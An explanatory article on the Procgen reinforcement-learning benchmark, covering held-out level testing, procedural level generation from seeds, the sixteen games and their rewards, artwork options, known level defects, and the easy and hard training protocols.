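# The Procgen benchmark: level generation, generalisation tests and learned reward models

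## Why reinforcement learning needed a test on unseen levels

The Procgen Benchmark, or Procgen, is a set of 16 small video games that OpenAI released in December 2019 for training and testing artificial agents. A program generates the levels of every game, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and then measure how well it plays others it has never seen. Procgen is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Reinforcement learning researchers had long tested agents on the same games and levels they used for training, so a high score could come from either skill at the game or memory of one route through it.

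### Agents, rewards and values

The agent is the program that plays the game. At each step it receives an observation, which in Procgen is a small colour picture of the game, and chooses an action, such as a step to the left or a jump. The game then advances and returns a reward, a number that is zero at most steps in many games. An episode is one run of the game from start to end. In CoinRun, the oldest of the Procgen games, the character starts at the far left of a level and a coin lies at the far right. The only reward is a fixed amount for taking the coin. The episode ends when the character takes the coin, dies or uses up 1,000 steps.

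The return is the total reward over an episode. In the standard formulation, which OpenAI's *Part 1* sets out for beginners, the agent's task is to maximise the expected return. Training usually works with a discounted version, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CoinRun, used γ = 0.999, so a coin 50 steps away counts for about 95 per cent of its reward and a coin 500 steps away for about 61 per cent.

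A policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or more often into a probability for each possible action. A value function gives the return that the agent can expect from its present situation if it keeps following its policy. If the coin is worth 10 and the policy reaches it half the time from a certain ledge, the value of standing on that ledge is 5 before discounting. Unlike reward, which the game gives immediately, value is a prediction that the agent must learn to make from experience, and in Procgen from pixels. A reward model is a network that researchers train on human or simulated judgements of play so that its output can replace the game's own score.

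Most Procgen experiments train the agent with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of play and adjusting the policy so that actions which turned out better than the value function predicted become more likely. A clipping rule keeps a single batch from changing the policy too far by removing the gain from moving an action's probability more than a set fraction (20 per cent in the paper's best-scoring version) away from its old value.

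The policy and the value function are usually two outputs of one convolutional network. This kind of neural network slides small learned filters across an image, so the same filter responds to an edge or a coin wherever it appears. Later layers combine these responses into larger features, and the last layers turn those features into action probabilities and a value estimate.

### What an Atari score left open

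The standard reinforcement learning test of the 2010s was the Arcade Learning Environment, a platform from 2013 on which agents play dozens of Atari 2600 games. It became famous through Deep Q-Networks (DQN), an algorithm that learned many of the games from the screen alone and reached human level in a large fraction of them. Although the games differ a great deal from one another, each game hardly changes between plays, because the console had no source of randomness and the emulator starts every game in the same state. The same actions therefore always lead to the same result.

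Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, showed that an algorithm can score well in some games under these conditions by memorisation alone. Their algorithm, the Brute, stores a tree of every history it has played through, follows the best path found so far and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better one. Nothing it learns on one branch carries over to another. After 50 million frames it averaged 6,909 points in Asterix and 1,432 in Space Invaders, compared with 3,501 and 673 for DQN. It did badly in the other three games tested (1.1 against DQN's 32.2 in Freeway), though under an earlier protocol it had beaten the best learning method at the time in 45 of 55 games.

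Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions, where at each step the emulator has a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. The Brute's score fell to 308 points in Asterix and 148 in Space Invaders, while DQN's scores stayed about the same, so DQN was not relying on a fixed sequence of moves. But sticky actions only detect this simplest kind of memorisation. An agent can respond to the screen at every step and still have learned responses to only a narrow range of screens, which is enough as long as the same screens keep coming back. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) made this objection to the Atari fixes in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that describes Procgen. They wrote that even with some noise in the controls, agents "perpetually encounter near-identical states".

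This failure is called overfitting. A model overfits when it does well on its training examples and poorly on new examples of the same kind. Researchers who train image classifiers guard against this by holding back a test set that the model never trains on. Reinforcement learning researchers usually had no such set, and their habit was to "train on the test set", in the words of *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018). As a result, they made little use of the usual remedies for overfitting, presumably because these bring no visible benefit when the training and test levels are the same.

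Some Atari games have extra modes that change a few details, and Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used these as a makeshift test set in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*. They trained DQN on a game's default mode for 50 million frames, then ran it in another mode without further training. In one mode of Space Invaders, the shields slide from side to side. The agent trained in the default mode scored 259 there, whereas an agent trained in that mode from the beginning scored 754. In Freeway, the player walks a chicken across a busy road, and going up while avoiding cars works in every mode. Even so, the transferred agent scored 15.8 in one mode, compared with 29.9 for an agent trained there from the beginning. The comparison is needed because a low score alone could mean that the new mode is harder.

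This problem persisted as scores on the original games improved. By 2020 learning agents had passed human performance on every Atari game in the usual suite. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made some of these games simpler by overwriting values in the console's memory. In their version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. Agents trained on the normal game played this version worse because they had learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Across 15 altered games, human players with a few minutes' practice on the originals improved in 13. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that play from pixels, lost more than half its performance in 10.

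### Too few levels, and a way to make more

The obvious solution is to hold some levels back for testing. Nichol and colleagues at OpenAI did this in April 2018 with three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games. Their benchmark has 58 levels, 47 for training and 11 for testing. Most of the objects and textures in the test levels also appear in the training levels, but in different layouts. An agent could train on the training levels without a time limit, and then had a million steps of practice on each test level.

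Training on other levels improved PPO's performance on the test levels. It scored 1,489 when it started from scratch and 3,128 when it had first trained on all 47 training levels together. Finishing a level instantly would score 10,000, and human players averaged 7,438. A script called JERK, which ignores the screen and replays the button sequences that have scored highest so far, got 1,904, more than PPO without prior training. PPO also overfitted during the joint training. After about 50 million steps, further progress on the training levels stopped helping on the test levels. Without any practice on a test level, its performance there barely rose after the first few million steps of joint training.

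Forty-seven levels are very few examples by the standards of machine learning, and the designers of a commercial game were never going to supply thousands more. Procedural generation, the creation of game content by an algorithm, can supply them. Game developers had used it to make levels, maps, quests and characters for decades before machine-learning researchers took it up. Risi and Togelius (2019), in *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation*, trace its main line back to *Rogue* (1980), whose creators wanted to be surprised by their own dungeons and so had a program build new ones for each game. *Elite* (1984) fitted thousands of planets into a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory by storing none of them and rebuilding each star system from a random seed whenever the player arrived.

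A level generator has to produce playable levels, so it must do more than shuffle parts. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) describes a generator for a simple version of *Zelda*. It first draws a maze with a standard maze algorithm and removes some of the walls at random. It then puts the player on a random empty tile, places a key and an exit door far from the player, and finally adds enemies, also at a distance. A difficulty setting from 0 to 1 controls the number of enemies and the complexity of the layout. Across the four games for which the team wrote generators, the number of possible levels ranged from around 10⁸ at low difficulty to 10²⁴ at high difficulty.

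Justesen and colleagues compared training on a fixed level with training on an endless supply of generated levels. They used the General Video Game AI framework, which has more than 160 simple games whose levels are grids of text characters, and trained agents with an algorithm related to PPO. An agent trained on a single hand-made Zelda level scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level, but did worse than random play on three of the other four hand-made levels. Agents that got a new generated level in every episode did much better on unseen levels. After 100 million steps, those trained at the highest difficulty averaged 4.38 out of 6.87 on unseen levels from the same generator, compared with 0.22 for random play.

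The same experiments showed that agents can overfit to the level generator, a limit that applies to every benchmark of this type, including Procgen. In Frogs, a version of *Frogger*, agents learned nothing when all training levels were at full difficulty. When the difficulty rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss, they learned to win 57 per cent of unseen generated levels at full difficulty, but they never won on the five levels that people had designed. The drop was smaller in Zelda, and in Solarfox, a game of collecting gems, agents played the hand-made levels about as well as the generated ones. How well agents generalise seems to depend on how closely the generator's levels resemble the ones they meet later.

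In 2018, OpenAI introduced CoinRun, a game that builds each level from a seed, an integer that fixes everything in the level. With 2³² seeds available, the researchers could make the training set as large or as small as they liked. The test was stricter than in the Sonic benchmark because the agent gets no practice on the test levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues found overfitting even with thousands of training levels. But CoinRun was only one game about running to the right, and a method that helps there may not help in other games. *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), OpenAI's release announcement, gives this as the reason for building a larger set. Procgen keeps CoinRun as its first game and adds 15 others, two of which, Miner and Leaper, draw directly on the work of Justesen and colleagues. OpenAI wanted as much variety between games as Atari offers, as well as variety within each game, which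 Atari lacks.

### Sample efficiency and generalisation

OpenAI built Procgen to measure two things. The first is sample efficiency, meaning how much play an agent needs before it plays well. To measure this, researchers train and test the agent on the full distribution, which is all the levels the generator can produce at the chosen difficulty. Practically every episode brings a new level, so remembering old ones is of little use. Researchers then compare the returns that agents reach after a given number of steps.

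The second is generalisation, or how well the agent plays levels it did not train on. To measure this, researchers train the agent on a finite set of levels and test it on the full distribution. The agent can replay the training levels for hundreds of millions of steps, so its experience is limited in variety rather than amount. Researchers usually summarise the results with the generalisation gap, which is the mean return on training levels minus the mean return on unseen levels.

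Learning speed and generalisation overlap, since an agent that meets a new level in every episode can only improve by learning things that hold across levels. In the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues accepted speed of learning on unlimited levels as a reasonable stand-in for generalisation. But they warned that well-chosen training settings can make an agent learn faster without generalising any better, and they preferred to measure generalisation directly on a fixed set of levels. A 2020 NeurIPS competition, described in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), ran thousands of submitted programs on Procgen to assess both learning speed and generalisation.

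Atari is still in use, and some researchers use it alongside Procgen, as in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). Researchers have also studied the generalisation test itself. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained PPO agents on eight of the Procgen games to find out what a reported generalisation gap depends on besides the agent's ability to generalise.

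## How a seed becomes a level and an image

Researchers control which levels a Procgen agent plays by choosing seeds. Together with the game's settings, a seed determines everything about a level, including its layout, its objects, when enemies appear, and the artwork.

### From a seed to a layout

Procgen builds each level with a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting integer, called the seed, into a long sequence of numbers with no obvious pattern. The program uses these numbers to make every choice in the level. In CoinRun, the choices include how many platform sections the level has, what type each section is, and where the crates and obstacles go. The program also picks a background and the images for the characters and objects. Because the same seed always gives the same sequence of numbers, it always produces an identical level.

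The seed selects a level but does not describe it. Tan, Wang and Wang (2023), in *C-Procgen*, call level generation a black box to its users. For example, a researcher cannot ask the original program for a level of Leaper, a road-crossing game, with exactly three lanes of traffic. Apart from a few general options, researchers can set only the range of seeds. One option sets the lowest seed and another sets the number of levels, where 0 means no limit. The program picks a level from that range at the start of each episode.

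Placing objects in a finished layout is mostly simple. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the program usually picks among the valid locations with equal probability, sometimes with an extra constraint such as keeping obstacles away from the player. Generating the layout takes more care, because walls and gaps placed at random would often cut the player off from the goal. Procgen uses several methods to do it.

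CaveFlyer, in which the player steers a spaceship through caves, generates its caves with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change at once according to a rule about their neighbours. To make a cave, a program typically fills the grid with a random mixture of rock and open space, then turns each cell into rock if most of its neighbours are rock and into open space otherwise. After a few rounds, the scattered rock merges into solid walls with winding passages between them. By default, CaveFlyer also removes passages that do not lead to the goal, so the player does not need to remember which branches it has already tried.

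Maze uses Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with a grid that has a wall between every pair of neighbouring cells. The algorithm goes through the walls in random order and removes each one only if no path yet connects the cells on either side. When it finishes, exactly one route joins any two cells, so the player can always reach the goal. Chaser, a game in the style of *Ms. Pac-Man*, starts from the same kind of maze and removes more walls until no dead ends remain.

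In Climber, the program places each platform within reach of the one before, so there is always a route to the top. It then adds stars and flying monsters near each platform with fixed probabilities. It leaves out any monster that would make the level impossible, and it always puts a star at the last platform. Ninja builds its ledges the same way but sometimes adds platforms that the player does not need.

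### What happens during play

The game's rules are deterministic, so the same situation and action always lead to the same next situation. In the space shooter StarPilot, enemies arrive throughout the episode, but the seed fixes each one's arrival time and type in advance. The seemingly random turns of the enemies in Chaser also derive from the level's seed.

An agent that repeats the same actions on the same seed will therefore get the same episode again, as it would on an Atari console, but in Procgen the next episode usually has a different level. The only randomness left during an episode comes from the agent's choice of actions.

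After every step, the program draws the game as a picture of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers in all. The picture is so coarse that in the largest mazes, which are 25 cells wide, a cell is less than three pixels across. *Understanding RL Vision*, an article about the inner workings of a network trained on CoinRun, shows the game at full resolution beside the blurry version the network received.

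In CaveFlyer and Jumper, the image shows only the part of the level around the player, so Jumper includes a small compass that shows the direction and distance of the goal. Other games also add information to the image, such as the keys the player holds in Heist or the time left in Plunder.

A single frame does not show how fast things are moving. OpenAI's original version of CoinRun painted the player's velocity into a corner of the image, and an option restores this in some games. Cobbe and colleagues report that leaving the velocity out made CoinRun significantly harder. But they also found that giving the agent several recent frames changed its performance only slightly, and that networks with a memory did about as well as networks without one, so one frame seems to hold enough information for most purposes.

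For each image, the agent chooses one of 15 actions, each of which stands for a button or a combination of buttons. People can also play, using the arrow keys and six letter keys whose functions depend on the game. OpenAI expects people to play at 15 steps per second, so a CoinRun episode that reaches its limit of 1,000 steps lasts a little over a minute. A single processor core can run thousands of steps per second, including drawing the images.

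All 16 games use the same image size and the same 15 actions, although most of the actions are unnecessary in a game like Maze, where the player only moves in four directions. Researchers can therefore train the same network design on every game without changing its input or output. Recent experiments, such as those in *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026), still use this shared format.

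### Five games in detail

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player has to get past stationary saws, pacing enemies and chasms to reach a coin worth 10 points. The coin is the only reward, so the return of an episode is either 10 or 0, and an agent that dies one step before the coin gets the same return as one that falls into the first chasm.

Maze also has a single reward of 10, given when a mouse finds a piece of cheese. There are no enemies or traps. The program chooses a maze size from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 with equal probability, so some levels take a few moves and others require a long route with many wrong turnings.

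In FruitBot, the player steers a robot through gaps in a series of walls as the level scrolls. Objects lie along the way, and on average half of them are fruit. Collecting a piece of fruit earns a small reward, and collecting any other object brings a larger penalty. The player also gets a large reward for reaching the end, and sometimes has to use a key to open a gate. FruitBot is the only Procgen game whose description includes negative rewards, which makes it useful for testing whether a network can tell good events from bad ones. The seed determines the size of the gaps and the number and position of the objects.

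StarPilot is a side-scrolling shooter with fast enemies, slow enemies and stationary gun turrets that take many hits to destroy. All of them aim directly at the player, so an agent that cannot dodge dies quickly. Meteors block the way, and clouds hide whatever is behind them. OpenAI's description does not explain the scoring, but *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that the player scores by shooting incoming targets. Rewards therefore come at many points during an episode, and an agent that survives longer has more chances to earn them.

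In BigFish the player starts as a small fish and grows by eating smaller ones, with size measured by width alone. Touching a larger fish ends the episode. Each fish eaten earns a small reward, and outgrowing all the others earns a large one and ends the episode. The maximum return is 40. The same fish can be deadly early in an episode and earn a reward later, so a network that predicts reward has to compare the fish's size with the player's. The seed fixes when and where the other fish appear.

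### The other eleven games

OpenAI usually describes a reward as small or large without giving the number. The amounts below for Climber and Ninja come from *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023), and those for CaveFlyer come from *DEIR* (2023), a paper on exploration. For Heist, Jumper and Leaper, where the player has one goal to reach, the table uses the maximum return that Cobbe and colleagues list.

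| Game | What the player does | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| BossFight | Dodges a large starship's attacks and shoots it when its shields are down | One for each round of damage, and a large one for destroying the ship |
| CaveFlyer | Flies through caves to a friendly ship, avoiding deadly obstacles | 10 for reaching the ship, 3 for each target shot |
| Chaser | Collects all the orbs in a maze while enemies give chase | Small for each orb, large for finishing |
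| Climber | Climbs platforms and collects stars, avoiding flying monsters | 1 for each star, 10 for collecting them all |
| Dodgeball | Throws balls at enemies in a room without touching the walls | Large bonus for reaching a platform that unlocks after all enemies are hit |
| Heist | Finds coloured keys in a maze and opens the locks that guard a gem | 10 for the gem |
| Jumper | Searches an open world for a carrot, using double jumps to reach high ledges | 10 for the carrot |
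| Leaper | Crosses lanes of cars, then hops across a river on logs | 10 for reaching the finish line |
| Miner | Digs through dirt for diamonds without being crushed, then finds the exit | Small for each diamond, larger for finishing |
| Ninja | Jumps across narrow ledges, avoiding bombs or clearing them with throwing stars | 10 for the mushroom at the end |
| Plunder | Fires at enemy pirate ships before time runs out | One for each enemy ship hit; hitting a friendly ship costs time |

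Each game also has its own time limit.

### What changes the task and what changes only the picture

In *Implicit Curriculum in Procgen Made Explicit*, Tan, Wang and Wang (2024) give the number of obstacles as an example of a task-relevant difference between levels of the same game, and the background image as a task-irrelevant one. They modified Procgen's source code to expose the choices normally hidden behind the seed, and listed the ranges of these choices for nine games on the easy setting.

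Some task-relevant choices have only a few possible values. Easy levels of Leaper have between zero and three lanes of road and always the same number of lanes of water, which gives four combinations. The rest of the variety in that game comes from the timing of the cars and logs and from the artwork. Other choices depend on each other. In Ninja, levels with only the smallest gaps have no bombs. When the program allows a second gap size, the bomb probability setting rises to 0.25, and with a third it rises to 0.5. In FruitBot, the number of fruits and the number of other objects can each range from 0 to 9.

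Visual style covers the backgrounds, themes and sprite variants. A sprite is a small image that represents a character or object, and a theme is a set of images that belong together. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020) describes CoinRun's themes as covering the style of the backgrounds, floors, player characters and moving obstacles. Every Procgen game varies its artwork from level to level, but some have many more images to choose from than others. Much of the artwork came from Kenney, a supplier of game graphics, and several of the backgrounds from artists at CraftPix.

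The seed determines both the layout and the artwork of a CoinRun level, so a particular layout always has the same look. The background doesn't affect the width of the chasms or the reward for the coin, but an agent that trains on a small set of seeds could learn to recognise a level by its background and recall what to do there, without looking at the obstacles.

In some games, however, the artwork matters. In FruitBot the player can tell whether an object is fruit only by its appearance. Replacing one picture of a fruit with another changes only the style, but replacing it with an egg changes the reward. In Plunder the program selects which types of ship are enemies in each level, and a picture in the bottom left corner shows the player which colour to shoot at. Shooting the same type of ship may earn points in one level and lose the player time in the next. StarPilot's clouds look like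 scenery but can hide an enemy. A network that learned to ignore appearance altogether would fail in these games, so a network has to learn from examples which visual differences matter.

### Switches for the artwork

Procgen has four options that change the artwork and leave the rules alone.

| Option | Default | Effect when changed |
|---|---|---|
| `use_backgrounds` | On | Replaces the backgrounds with plain black |
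| `restrict_themes` | Off | Uses a single theme in games that have several |
| `use_monochrome_assets` | Off | Replaces the designed images with rectangles of one colour |
| `use_generated_assets` | Off | Replaces the designed images with randomly generated ones |

With these options, a researcher can keep the game the same and test how much of an agent's difficulty comes from the game's appearance. Turning off the backgrounds removes most of the variation that has nothing to do with the task, but the characters and objects still vary. Restricting the themes reduces that variation too. Using coloured rectangles removes the most, because it takes away shapes and textures as well. OpenAI recommends using them with a single theme, presumably because the same kind of object could otherwise have a different colour in each theme. Generated images replace the designed pictures without making the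 game look plainer.

OpenAI added the first three options in the table after the original release, according to release notes copied on PyUp, a site that tracks Python packages. Researchers who used the earliest version therefore had to edit the code to get the same effect.

### Known defects

The largest known defect is in Jumper, where the player starts on top of an obstacle or the carrot in about 7 per cent of levels. The episode then ends after one step whatever the agent does, nearly always without reward. A perfect player would therefore average only a little over 9.3 points, although the official maximum is 10. This contradicts Cobbe and colleagues' estimate that more than 99 per cent of levels in every game can be solved.

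The other problems are smaller. In about 0.5 per cent of CaveFlyer levels, the player starts next to an enemy and dies on the first step. Miner occasionally produces a level in which the player cannot reach the exit or one of the diamonds. In BigFish, the player sometimes gets stuck at the edge of the screen.

OpenAI knows about all four problems and has chosen not to fix them. A repaired generator would produce different levels, so new scores would not be comparable with published ones. The choice is reasonable for comparing algorithms, since every agent faces the same bad levels. The problems matter more when someone wants to know why an agent failed, because bad levels cause some of the failures in Jumper.

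OpenAI labels the official repository "Maintenance", meaning users can expect bug fixes and minor updates, but there has been little sign of either. The latest package, version 0.10.7, dates from January 2022 and supports Python 3.7 to 3.10. ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, found no code changes or issue activity in the 90 days before a check in August 2025. Its records from May 2026 show 19 open issues and an upload to the repository that March, but no new package. OpenAI has archived the separate code for training agents on Procgen, but not this repository.

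Researchers who need a newer setup can use EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of a game in parallel. EnvPool's *Procgen* page describes a port based on version 0.10.7 with the same default artwork settings, and shows the port's first frames beside reference images.

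## Easy and hard levels, finite sets and the full distribution

Researchers setting up a Procgen experiment choose how difficult the levels are and, independently, how many of them the agent may train on. Readers often confuse these two choices. Papers usually describe the test levels as the "full distribution", and "full" is easily misread as "hard".

### Two separate settings

The `distribution_mode` option sets the difficulty. Every game has an easy and a hard mode, and hard is the default. The option changes the distribution from which the program draws levels, so it makes difficult levels more or less common without fixing the difficulty of any single level. Cobbe and colleagues point out that levels vary widely in difficulty within both modes.

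The options `start_level` and `num_levels` set which seeds the program may use. If `start_level` is 0 and `num_levels` is 200, every training episode uses a seed from 0 to 199. If `start_level` is 1000 and `num_levels` is 500, the training set is different, with seeds from 1000 to 1499. If `num_levels` is 0, the default, there is no limit and the agent trains on the full distribution.

Any difficulty can be combined with any number of levels. The same seed gives different levels on easy and hard, because the program uses its random numbers to choose from ranges that depend on the difficulty. An agent trained on seeds 0 to 199 on easy has therefore not seen the levels those seeds produce on hard.

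Four combinations have a standard use:

| Difficulty | Training levels | What researchers measure | Training steps | Approximate cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | All | Sample efficiency | 25 million | 3 GPU-hours |
| Easy | 200 | Generalisation | 25 million | 3 GPU-hours |
| Hard | All | Sample efficiency | 200 million | 24 GPU-hours |
| Hard | 500 | Generalisation | 200 million | 24 GPU-hours |

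OpenAI's training code includes a command for each combination of difficulty and level set, with results stored in folders whose names begin with `easy-all`, `easy-200`, `hard-all` and `hard-500`. These labels are clearer than many descriptions in later papers because they always give both settings.

The numbers are recommendations that the software does not enforce. A researcher can train on 500 easy levels or 200 hard ones, or stop after a million steps, so a paper has to state the difficulty, number of levels and number of steps for its scores to be comparable with others.

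### The cost of each protocol

The hard protocol needs about eight times as much computation as the easy one. On hard, Cobbe and colleagues used about 24 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), plus 60 hours on ordinary processor cores, to train PPO on one game for 200 million steps. Tan and colleagues needed 2.5 to 3 hours for 25 million steps on an NVIDIA T4 GPU, consistent with OpenAI's estimate for easy. Results vary between runs, so researchers usually repeat them. Three runs on each of the 16 games would take about 144 GPU-hours on easy and 1,150 on hard.

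Cobbe and colleagues call the choice of 200 million steps arbitrary and say it follows the custom for Atari. They chose 500 levels because, in their experiments on hard levels, agents began to generalise at around that number. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a thesis on how to choose training levels, gives the same numbers as Cobbe and colleagues for both the easy and hard protocols.

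The agent also gets more practice on each level in the hard protocol. Dividing the steps by the number of levels gives an average of 125,000 steps per level on easy and 400,000 on hard. A CoinRun episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so the agent plays each training level an average of at least 125 times on easy and 400 on hard.

OpenAI's PPO settings are otherwise almost the same for easy and hard levels. PPO collects play from 64 copies of the game at once on easy and from 256 on hard. Each batch contains 256 steps from every copy, so a complete run has about 1,500 batches on easy and about 3,050 larger batches on hard.

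Generalisation gaps from the easy and hard protocols are therefore difficult to compare. If an agent has a larger gap on hard, the cause could be the difficulty of the levels, the larger number of them or the extra practice on each. To isolate the effect of difficulty, a researcher would have to keep the number of levels and the amount of training the same.

### What easy mode changes

The difference between the modes is clearest in Maze. Cobbe and colleagues give a range of 3 to 25 cells in each direction, which applies to hard mode. Tan and colleagues give a range of 3 to 15 cells for easy mode. The largest easy maze has 225 cells, compared with 625 for the largest hard one.

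Maze sizes in easy and hard mode overlap a great deal. If every size is equally likely, about 57 per cent of hard mazes are no larger than the largest easy maze. In a random pair with one maze from each mode, the easy one is larger about a quarter of the time. In their first paper on C-Procgen, their modified version of the benchmark, Tan and colleagues use screenshots to argue that some easy levels are harder than some hard ones.

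C-Procgen's default settings reproduce easy mode. Tan and colleagues list the following ranges, in addition to those for FruitBot and Leaper in the previous section:

| Game | What varies between easy levels | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| BossFight | Number of rounds against the boss | 1 to 3 |
| BossFight | Boss's health in each round | 1 to 5 |
| Climber | Number of platforms | 1 to 10 |
| CoinRun | Number of platform sections | Five values |
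| CoinRun | Setting that controls how often pits appear | Three values |
| Dodgeball | Number of enemies | 1 to 4 |
| Heist | Number of keys | 1 to 3 |
| Heist | Size of the maze | 3, 5, 7 or 9 |
| Maze | Size of the maze | 3 to 15 |
| Ninja | Number of platform sections | Five values |

Some easy levels hardly test the agent. Leaper's four combinations of road and water lanes are equally likely, so a quarter of its easy levels have no cars or river, and the player only has to walk to the finish line. OpenAI trained agents that could not see the screen as a baseline for its scores. These agents averaged 3 points out of 10 in easy Leaper and 1.5 in hard Leaper, so they reached the finish in about 30 and 15 per cent of levels respectively. Most of their success on easy levels probably came from those without traffic or water.

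From hard to easy mode, the same baseline rises from 1 point to 3 in Jumper and from 2 to 3.5 in Heist, but stays at 5 in CoinRun. Easy mode seems to add many trivial levels in some games and few in others. In Miner, the maximum return falls from 20 on hard to 13 on easy, presumably because there are fewer diamonds to collect.

OpenAI does not say in its documentation whether easy and hard levels use the same range of artwork. It provides separate options for backgrounds and themes, but a game's code could still choose artwork differently in each mode. A difference in scores between the modes could then come from the layouts, the artwork or both, so anyone using the modes to study the effect of visual style should check that game's code first.

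According to its documentation, C-Procgen no longer fully supports the original options for choosing seeds. This is a drawback for generalisation tests because researchers lose some control over which individual levels the agent sees. However, they can control the distribution of levels, for example by allowing only mazes of a certain size. They can also give different settings to copies of a game that run in parallel, whereas the original program gives every copy in a group the same difficulty.

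### Memory, exploration and extreme modes

The option `distribution_mode` has three more values, each available in only some games. EnvPool lists the games for each:

| Mode | Games |
|---|---|
| Memory | CaveFlyer, Dodgeball, Heist, Jumper, Maze, Miner |
| Exploration | CaveFlyer, Climber, CoinRun, Heist, Jumper, Leaper, Maze, Ninja |
| Extreme | Chaser, Dodgeball, Leaper, StarPilot |

Memory mode makes the world larger and requires the agent to remember what it has seen. In Dodgeball, Heist, Maze and Miner, the agent sees only a small area around itself. CaveFlyer and Jumper already limit the view, so memory mode instead keeps the dead ends that the program normally removes. Cobbe and colleagues write that six games have a memory mode but list seven, including CoinRun. EnvPool's list contains the same games except CoinRun.

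Exploration mode tests whether an agent can find a reward that it is very unlikely to reach by chance. OpenAI picked one difficult level by hand for each of the eight games. The mode selects hard levels and overrides any values the researcher entered for `num_levels` and `start_level`, setting the first to 1 and the second to the seed of the chosen level. It is therefore an exception to the rule that difficulty and the number of levels are independent.

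Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO on each of these levels for 200 million steps, and its average return was 0 in all eight games. PPO makes progress in the same games when it trains on many levels, because some levels are easy enough to solve by luck, and what the agent learns on those helps it with the others. Exploration mode doesn't measure generalisation, since the agent trains and plays on a single level.

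Four games also have an extreme mode, which Cobbe and colleagues do not use in their experiments. In EnvPool, each combination of game and mode has its own name, such as `BigfishEasy-v0`, so users have to state the difficulty when they choose a game.

Normally, the episode ends when the agent finishes a level, and the program picks a new level. With the `use_sequential_levels` option on, the episode continues on another level, whose seed the program derives from the current one. If `num_levels` is also 1, the agent plays the same series of levels every time, much as it would in an ordinary console game.

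### What "full distribution" means

Suppose a researcher trains an agent on 200 easy levels of CoinRun and tests it on the full distribution. The test levels are also easy. The generator chooses the number of sections and the pits from the same ranges, with the same probabilities, and only the seeds differ.

The test levels are on average about as difficult as the training levels, so if the agent does worse on the test, it has learned things that worked only on its 200 training levels. A reader who takes "full" to mean "hard" may instead blame harder levels. If the agent does equally well on the test, the same reader may conclude that it can also play hard levels, which nobody has tested.

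Some papers are easy to misread because they don't state the difficulty where they describe the experiment. In the main text of *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin, Chamberlain and colleagues (2022) say they train on the first 200 levels of each game and evaluate on "the full distribution of levels". *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which follows their protocol, specifies easy difficulty, with seeds 0 to 199 for training and "all levels of the easy distribution" for testing.

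Other papers use the phrase "full distribution" when the levels are hard. *DEIR*, for example, reports results for hard mode with episodes from the full distribution of levels. Here "hard" gives the difficulty, and "full" means that the agent is not restricted to a finite set of levels. The phrase has the same meaning in all these papers, so readers have to find the difficulty elsewhere in the text.

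The default settings can cause the same mistake in code. A researcher who sets `num_levels` to 200 but forgets `distribution_mode` will train on 200 hard levels. Someone who chooses easy only for the training environment will test the agent on hard levels. The program would give no warning, because both settings are valid, and the result would look like an unusually large generalisation gap.

Researchers also disagree about whether the full distribution should include the training levels. *DRED* (2024), a paper on choosing levels for training, leaves them out of the test, as does *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which argues that this makes the benchmark harder. The choice makes almost no difference to the score, because with 500 training levels and billions of possible seeds, fewer than one test episode in a million would use a training level.

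### Which settings researchers use now

OpenAI intended the hard levels to be the main setting and offered the easy ones to people with less computing power, but many recent papers on generalisation use easy levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, from August 2026, uses easy levels with seeds 0 to 199 for training and seeds from 200 upwards for testing, and describes this as the standard protocol for generalisation. *DRED* also uses easy levels, with the recommended 200 levels and 25 million steps.

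Limited resources are at least part of the reason for using easy mode. *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2024) gives this reason for its experiments, and it also reduces the agent's play in the real games to 1 million steps, far below the recommended 25 million. The agent then trains for another million steps on play generated by a world model, a neural network that has learned to imitate the game.

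*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) also uses a world model and keeps the limit of 200 training levels, but the agent never plays the real games during training. The world model learns from a million recorded steps per game, and the agent then trains inside it for 5 million steps. Both papers keep the usual number of levels but change the amount and type of experience, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of an agent trained on the real game for 25 million steps.

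The organisers of the 2020 NeurIPS competition also evaluated submissions on easy levels. Entrants could set a different difficulty in their configuration, but the evaluation always changed it back to easy.

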